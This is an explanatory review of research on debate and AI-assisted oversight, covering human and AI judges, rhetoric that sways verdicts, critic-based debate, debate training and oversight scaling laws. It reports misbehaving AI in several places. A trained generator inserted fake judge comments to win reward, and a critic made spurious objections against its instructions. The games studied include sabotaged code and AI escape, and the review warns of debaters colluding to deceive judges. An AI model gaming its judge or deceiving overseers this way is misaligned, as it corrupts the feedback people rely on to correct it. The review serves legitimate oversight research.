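People became more confident after both debate and consultancy. In the 2026 study, participants' mean confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, although consultancy did not improve their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session. These judges' confidence rose by about 10 points after debate and 20 after consultancy.

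Rahman and colleagues also reported Brier scores, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy. They were overconfident after both formats, most of all when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

A supervisor could still use confidence to decide which verdicts to accept. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements made with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. Only 28% of judgements met that threshold, so the supervisor would need another way to settle most questions. People who were unsure before the debate gained about four points more from it than people who were sure, but the difference was not significant.

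### Three people instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested small juries. To study voting, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted the answers they had already given, without bringing the groups together. Under a simple majority, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes counted in proportion to confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

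These gains of 19 points make voting look more powerful than it is. If three people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p<sup>2</sup>(3 − 2p)

If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, their majority vote is right more often than p when p is above a half and less often when it is below. Individuals started slightly below 50% and finished at 59%, so voting lowered the starting score and raised the final one. With p at 59%, a majority of three should be right about 63% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%. The benefit of a jury is better measured by comparing three people with one after the debate, which shows a gain of about 4 points for majority voting and 7 for weighted voting. Weighting votes by confidence changed the result for only two groups out of 72, so its advantage over majority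 voting is unproven.

The group's initial beliefs mattered much more. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83% of the time when most members had begun with a true general belief about the topic, and 42% of the time when most had begun with a false one.

Discussing the debate after reading it did not improve accuracy. One set of participants read a debate, answered, and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another set, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase well within what chance could produce, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

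### The same debates with AI judges

The 2026 study's results for AI judges are more mixed than its title's claim that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker AI models do not. The table shows results for models that were given no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
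| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so debate could raise their accuracy only a little and could also lower it. The order of the arguments strongly affected the small models. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second.

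Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, so that they would have something to correct. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after a debate if its assigned belief was true, and less accurate if it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both cases, and its overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. These results are hard to compare with the human ones, because a model that keeps a false belief may just be following its instructions rather than failing to learn, as a person would be.

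Rahman and colleagues had better results with a similar method. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. Its accuracy after debates was 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Carro and colleagues suggest that their own instructions may have overridden more of the models' knowledge.

Panels of AI judges seldom did better than single ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during discussion. Copies in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. Panels of seven that mixed models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, but the researchers also gave these judges varied personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain the gain.

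### How presentation moves verdicts

All these experiments measured whether people's judgements became more accurate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026, tests whether style alone can change who wins a debate. The researchers used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. Both AIs had the whole story. Each of the 369 participants read one debate without having read the story, then said who they thought was guilty, with a small bonus for being right.

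Some participants read an ordinary debate. Others read one in which the researchers had altered one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, such as the tendency to trust longer answers or technical language. They altered the honest side in half of these debates and the dishonest side in the other half. They then fitted the model

logit P(Y = 1) = α + βX

where Y is 1 if the participant chose side A, and X is 1 if side A's speeches were altered, −1 if side B's were, and 0 if neither's were. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. They reported the effect as a change in probability:

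Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The result was 8.6 points in favour of the altered side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = .002). Because of the factor of one half, the full swing is twice as large. Side A would win about 17 points more often with its own speeches altered than with its opponent's altered.

The researchers targeted four biases, with estimated effects between 7.1 and 11.1 points. The mixture of rhetoric worked, but none of the four effects was significant on its own, so the experiment doesn't show which kinds work.

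The rhetoric in that mixture was also selected for its effect on AI models. Before the human study, six models judged every altered debate. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and rewrote the others until they passed. Rhetoric that hadn't been filtered this way might move people less. But training a debater to win filters rhetoric much more thoroughly, so 8.6 points isn't an upper limit.

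Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But that debater always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. With only four stories, the 22-point gap could partly reflect which mysteries were easier.

Some people were less swayed by the rhetoric. The 88 participants who later identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among the 242 who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The people who noticed the rhetoric or focused on evidence may already have been better judges, so neither comparison shows that training judges to do the same would help.

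### Why both 2026 results can be true

Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while the detective study compared debates with each other. The detective study had no answers from before the debate and no consultancy group, so it can't show whether debate helped. Reading a debate can make people more accurate on average even if a change in its style would have altered many of their verdicts.

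Suppose the honest side wins 59% of plain debates, as in the pooled human results, and rhetoric is worth 9 points to whichever side uses it. These numbers come from different tasks, so the example is only an illustration. A debater facing a plain-speaking opponent would then win this often:

| | Plain speech | Rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the truth | 59% | 68% |
| Arguing for a falsehood | 41% | 50% |

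An AI rewarded for winning still does best by arguing for the right answer, whichever style it uses. But it also learns to add the rhetoric, which helps it half as much as being right does. If only the dishonest side has learned to use rhetoric, the honest side wins 50% of debates, so the judge does no better than chance.

The detective study altered only one side at a time, so we don't know what happens when both sides use rhetoric. The effects might cancel out, but they wouldn't if rhetoric is more useful for hiding a weak case than for presenting a strong one. The average of 8.6 points combines both kinds of case, so it can't show whether this is true. The researchers also didn't train any debaters, so the study doesn't show how often an AI would learn these tricks by itself.

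### Choosing baselines, judges and juries

An experiment on debate should record each judge's answer beforehand. Without those answers, 57.6% accuracy looks poor and 84% looks excellent, although both groups may have started near chance and the second had verified quotations to help them. The experiment should also compare debate with advisers of varying reliability, because much of the result depends on the choice to use advisers who are right 50% of the time. Some judges should spend the same amount of time with the evidence but no debaters, since a gain after debate might come from the extra information or from considering the question a second time.

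A supervisor can choose judges whose general beliefs differ, so that fewer of them make the same mistake. Choosing judges with the right beliefs would raise accuracy, but if she knew which beliefs were right, she would hardly need judges. She can also show half of the judges the debate in reverse order, and treat the question as unsettled if the verdict depends on who spoke first.

For juries, the human results favour separate votes over discussion, which took more time and made jurors more confident but not more accurate. Whether to use a jury depends on what the verdict is for. When engineers train a model on thousands of verdicts, random errors matter less, so the model probably learns more from three people each judging a different debate than from three people judging the same one. A jury makes more sense for a single decision that has to be right, such as whether to release a system.

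## Does debate work when a weaker AI is the judge?

Debate between strong AIs helps some weaker AI judges and makes no difference to others. On code and logic problems, judges improved in three of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested in 2026, apparently because the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. In a second 2026 experiment, training a model against a critic kept the model from learning to fool its judge, but its best accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. Both experiments used only problems with checkable answers, and the researchers don't know whether the results carry over to questions without them.

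### Why an AI takes the judge's place

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges to save money and try out variations faster. Their paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compares debate with its alternatives on nine tasks, using about five million model calls. Training needs even more verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, points out that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or fragments of words), which nobody could read quickly enough to reward.

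The AI judge may also be more than a stand-in for a human, because the same team expects developers to use today's models to reward the next generation during training. People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, without judging the outputs themselves. An experiment with a weak AI judge tests that arrangement fairly directly.

Experiments with AI judges are weaker evidence about human judges. In most of them, the judge and the debaters come from the same family of models, so the judge may follow the debaters' arguments unusually well and also miss the same mistakes. A bad result can also mislead, because Kenton and colleagues suspect that standard training prepares a model to answer questions directly but gives it little practice at weighing two opposed arguments, which people do all the time. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to people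 and AI judges, the people became more accurate, while the AI judges' results were mixed. Experiments with AI judges can show whether a weaker model can use something in a stronger model's arguments, but not whether a person would.

### When the judge can see everything

Much of the early evidence for debate came from questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the gains would persist without that advantage. In three of their nine tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. In five others, on subjects such as maths, logic and science, nobody had any extra information. The ninth used images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were four models of equal or lower ability.

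Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test compares debate with the judge answering alone. When only the debaters could see the article, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than alone. Judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results on the five text tasks depended on which model was judging. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone (p = .037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate, perhaps because it was too weak to learn much from one. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most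 informative judges, and concluded that debate helped them slightly or not at all.

In another test, the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so training on the judge's verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. With an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

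### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything and did not assign sides to the debaters. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of it, the critic, reads the solution, decides whether it is right and explains why. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compare this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. No model has to argue for something it considers false, which makes this form of consultancy a stronger baseline than one in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

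The problems were 976 programming-contest questions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right solutions and for recognising wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions were right, a judge that approved every solution would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 would be 0.756 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones.

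The table shows how often each model solved the problems by itself, followed by the judge's macro-F1 in four conditions. In the "solution only" condition, the judge saw the proposer's solution without any speeches defending or attacking it.

| Stronger model / judge | Solved alone | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
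| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

In the first three pairings, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1). In the last two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant. The gain depends partly on how the judge's instructions are worded. When the researchers simplified the instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge did better under consultancy and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points.

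A commenter objected that macro-F1 might overstate the benefit of debate. The metric favours judges whose verdicts are evenly divided, and consultancy makes judges approve too often. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 percentage points in the three successful pairings. They also calculated how judges would score on the code problems if they guessed at random but approved solutions as often as the larger Qwen judge did. The gap between debate and consultancy would be about one point, rather than the observed 14.

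Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, without much change in how often it rejected correct ones. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections if the verdicts will be used to train a model, because approving a wrong solution rewards faulty reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

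Speeches after the first critique added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and one critique reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For labelling answers, a single critique can therefore replace the full debate and takes less computation.

### The critic has to beat the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely reporting them. For example, if a critic tells Ann that Massachusetts spent more in 2007 than in 2002, she can check the claim by looking up the two totals, or merely note that the critic disagrees and move on.

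Debate didn't help in the two pairings where the critic had little or no advantage over the judge at classifying solutions. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge alone, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that doesn't explain why debate failed in two of them.

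The researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see whether the judges had checked the claims. In the successful pairings, judges worked through the problem themselves in 91% to 100% of the debates. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge also checked less once a critic had spoken.

The evidence for the second half of the condition is weaker than it looks. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge simply copied the critic's verdict. The larger Qwen judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make most of their mistakes on hard problems, so some of that drop would have happened even without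 copying. Still, Elasky and colleagues concede that the judges may mostly have been accepting the critics' verdicts without evaluating them.

Five pairings are also too few to separate the possible causes. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so either part could explain the result, as could a general lack of ability in the judges. Every judge also came from the same model family as its critic.

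When the researchers added maths problems, debate beat consultancy in two of three pairings. In one of them, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 under consultancy and 0.746 after a debate. Hearing one side's defence had lowered its score, and adding the critic only brought it back to about the solution-only level.

The practical advice still seems sound. Before relying on an AI critic, a developer can test on problems with known answers whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone. That test can't show what will happen once the critic has a reason to mislead. Here it had none, because it was free to agree and nobody trained it to win. The same commenter said this made the set-up more like a grader with extra help than a debate.

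### Training a model against a critic

The original proposal was to train AIs by having them debate, and few experiments have done that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in a judge's accuracy from such training. In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* asked a different question, which was whether the trained model itself gives better answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI does the rating. Each round of training went as follows:

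1. A generator receives a competition-style maths problem and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. If a fraction r of the votes accept the answer, the generator's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The generator and the critic are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed during training. It could solve about 67% of the held-back problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

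The researchers compared this with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the baseline, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the other, a program rewarded the model based on whether its final answer matched the known one, which gives a rough upper limit on how well training with a judge's rewards could work. The debate and baseline runs used the known answers only to measure results.

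The best accuracy on held-back problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on verified answers. The "performance gap recovered" is debate's gain over the baseline as a share of the largest gain available:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

So debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Small errors could change this figure a lot, because it is a ratio of two small differences and the upper limit came from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would have been about 37%, and one point lower would have made it about 57%.

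### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

The baseline's 72.6% is its peak accuracy during training. After that, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because the model was getting better at convincing the judge of wrong answers. Engineers with an answer key could have stopped at the peak, but they wouldn't have needed an AI judge. Without a key, they would have seen only the rising reward and kept training. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so the stopping point mattered much less.

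The researchers tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge's score declined steadily in the baseline but held up for much longer with debate. The baseline model had learned, among other tricks, to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

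Tricks like these probably generalize faster than mathematical skill, because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while a method for solving one problem may be useless on another. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions, much as human raters do in RLHF, didn't help either. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

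The critic is also rewarded for convincing the judge, and it has the advantage of seeing the solution first. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Accuracy collapsed in those runs because the judge rejected nearly every solution, so r was close to zero for right and wrong answers alike and the generator had little to learn from. The researchers then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and all three limits kept training stable.

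The critic still behaved badly. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because the reward for winning outweighed the instructions. It found real gaps in some solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. The Google DeepMind team accepts some of this dishonesty as long as the answers improve, because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer.

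A further test suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The researchers used the known answers to train a critic, rewarding it either for classifying solutions correctly or for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. A critic that is more accurate than the judge may therefore still fail to convince it.

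Letting the generator reply to the critique helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to under fifty words, which left it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. This weaker judge stayed accurate for longest when the generator could reply, and the generator's final accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. Early runs with the normal judge had shown no benefit from a reply. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals added nothing for capable judges, though they measured verdicts rather than the effects of training.

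Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their generator also became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections and their judge got worse. Their model could already solve most of the problems they used, which may be why they limited how long it could reason. The Google DeepMind experiment used harder problems, more capable models and a strict limit on critiques, and it isn't yet clear which of these differences protected its judge.

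Both experiments scored only the final answer. A judge that finds a flaw in the working still has to decide whether the answer is right, which may mean solving the problem from scratch. In theory, finding one false step should be enough, so this scoring removes some of debate's advantage. On questions of taste or research strategy, there may be no definite error for the critic to find, and a weak judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

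### What happens as the gap grows

In these experiments the judge was only moderately weaker than the model it supervised. To estimate how larger gaps would matter, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side oversees the other. They rated the models with the Elo system used in chess, giving each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

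1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>)

They then fitted curves relating these ratings to a model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which models' answers users prefer. A 400-point gap in that ranking means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight at that gap.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
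|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which answer is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate did best by a wide margin, but its 51.7% is only slightly better than guessing, because Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, which give the judge two answers to choose from. The estimates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. The trends within debate were more encouraging. More capable judges did better on most of the question sets, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge, presumably because each faced an equally capable opponent.

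These estimates already allow for supervision in steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, so adding steps can't make up for a method that is unreliable at each one. Suppose the model being overseen is 500 points ahead of its overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the oversight game, and that both sides' skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The formula then gives a single step about a 15% chance of success. Two steps raise the chance to about 18%, since each succeeds 43% of the time, and three lower it to about 16%.

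The calculation also depends on the debaters really opposing each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The Google DeepMind team hopes to avoid this by starting debate training while the models are still well-behaved enough not to collude, and by setting rewards so that one debater's gain is the other's loss.

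## What kind of AI assistance improves human accuracy?

AI assistance seems to work best when it gives people evidence they can check and leaves the verdict to them. In a Google DeepMind fact-checking study, search results and quotations improved raters' accuracy, while adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. The benefit of evidence disappeared once the raters had more practice. Sending people only the cases where the AI was unsure improved accuracy for longer in that study, but produced almost no gain in two broader tests in 2026.

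### When help pays

Advice from an AI usually helps people when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong. Let q be the share of cases in which the AI is right, g the accuracy people gain on those cases by seeing its advice, and l the accuracy they lose on the rest. The advice raises their overall accuracy only if

qg > (1 − q)l

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* gives an example on each side of this line. People answered 3,957 questions on tasks such as spotting a chatbot's lie or an AI agent's unsafe plan, and the study took the most common answer of three raters. Some raters saw three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, each with a short reason. Others worked through subtasks that a Gemini model had split the question into, many of them already answered.

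| Type of help | AI right (q) | Gain when AI is right (g) | Loss when AI is wrong (l) | qg | (1 − q)l | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 65.3% | 7.3 points | 16.1 points | 4.8 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| Subtasks | 63.4% | 11.5 points | 14.4 points | 7.3 | 5.3 | +2.0 |

Assistance improves accuracy on average only if the AI is right in more than a fraction l/(g + l) of cases. This threshold is about 69% for the candidate answers and 56% for the subtasks, so the first AI was just below its threshold and the second was above. These figures only approximate the effect of advice, because the researchers did not design the comparison to isolate it. They also judged the AI's accuracy by the answers it gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice a rater saw.

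The condition compares the same people's accuracy with and without assistance, but a supervisor could also ignore the people and use the AI's answer. Raters with the three candidate answers reached 61.7% accuracy, while Sonnet alone reached 65.3%. Complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, is therefore harder to achieve than an improvement in the person's accuracy.

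### Sandwiching

To test whether an oversight method works, researchers need to know the right answers, but the method is meant for questions whose answers the supervisors don't know. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

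Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. The researchers used published answers in place of experts.

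| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they had unaided, closing roughly 55% and 63% of the gap to the experts on the two tasks. But the experiment was very small, with four participants on each task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth participant from each group for doing too well unaided, because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after every question so that people could learn which strategies worked, which is feedback a real supervisor would not have.

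Participants learned to use the model as a source of evidence and to be wary of its conclusions. On exam questions, they asked it for specific facts and definitions before asking about the whole question, and one said this kept them from believing false answers. Some asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation each time, to catch inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up. They still sometimes accepted confident-sounding false claims that they couldn't check.

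*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends the design to tasks without a fixed list of answers, in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language but cannot review the code the AI produces.

### AI critics for human raters

An AI can also help a rater by pointing out flaws. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to read a question and an answer and write a critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to the kind of code that OpenAI's raters were checking in practice. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT so that there would be known flaws to look for. They then trained a critic, CriticGPT, on contractors' ratings of its critiques.

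CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more invented ones and quibbles, so the researchers had to balance catching real problems against avoiding spurious ones. A reviewer who believes an invented flaw may reject good code that she would otherwise have accepted, which is part of the loss l.

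When McAleese and colleagues gave reviewers CriticGPT's comments as a first draft, the reviewers mainly acted as a filter, often deleting comments but less often adding their own. Reviewers and CriticGPT together caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist, which is useful if false alarms do serious harm. As with AI judges, much depends on whether the critic is better than the person at spotting errors.

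### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in performance as effect sizes, meaning the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the human or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

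The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the better member. If the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One team of researchers had used the same interface and similarly accurate AIs for two quite different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
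| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, advice works worst when the AI is better than the supervisor at the task, which is when she most needs it. The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a set of options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, although the gain could have been due to chance. In over 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

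Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the original, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

The two analyses differ on whether explanations and a division of labour help. In the 2024 data, neither made a significant difference, but only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. In the 2026 data, people gained more over their unaided score when the AI gave explanations (p = .002), and people and AI together did better by both measures when they handled different parts of the work. These are correlations across very different experiments, so other features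 of the experiments may explain them. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

If advice works best where people are better than the AI, a supervisor could look for those cases and send people only those. In confidence-based routing, the AI's answer stands when its confidence is above some threshold, and a person decides the rest. The change in overall accuracy is

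s(h − a)

where s is the share of cases sent to people, and h and a are the accuracy of the people and of the AI on those cases. People can be worse than the AI overall and still improve the result, provided they are better on the cases they receive.

Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was the ground truth. The AI rater, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that produced it as the AI's confidence.

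The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human raters were recruited online without any test of their fact-checking skill. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote (84.7% in the paper's appendix). On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the humans were more accurate than the AI. The numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

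| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 | not used |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |

The AI alone got 1,682 sentences right. Replacing its verdict with the human one on the 280 uncertain sentences adds 31 correct answers, for a total of 1,713, or 89.3%. The formula gives the same gain of about 1.6 points (14.6% of the sentences times 10.8 points). The gain was statistically significant (p = .012), but Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same data they used to measure the gain, which makes it look somewhat larger than it would on new sentences. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold.

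Routing worked here because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because the sentences that were hard for the AI were less hard for people.

### Evidence or verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tried to help people with the uncertain sentences. The AI was less accurate than people on these, so its advice could easily have made them less accurate. They divided raters into ten groups averaging about 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The evidence was word-for-word quotations from web pages, with links. In a "debate" version, raters saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

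The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for the most informative groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
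| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

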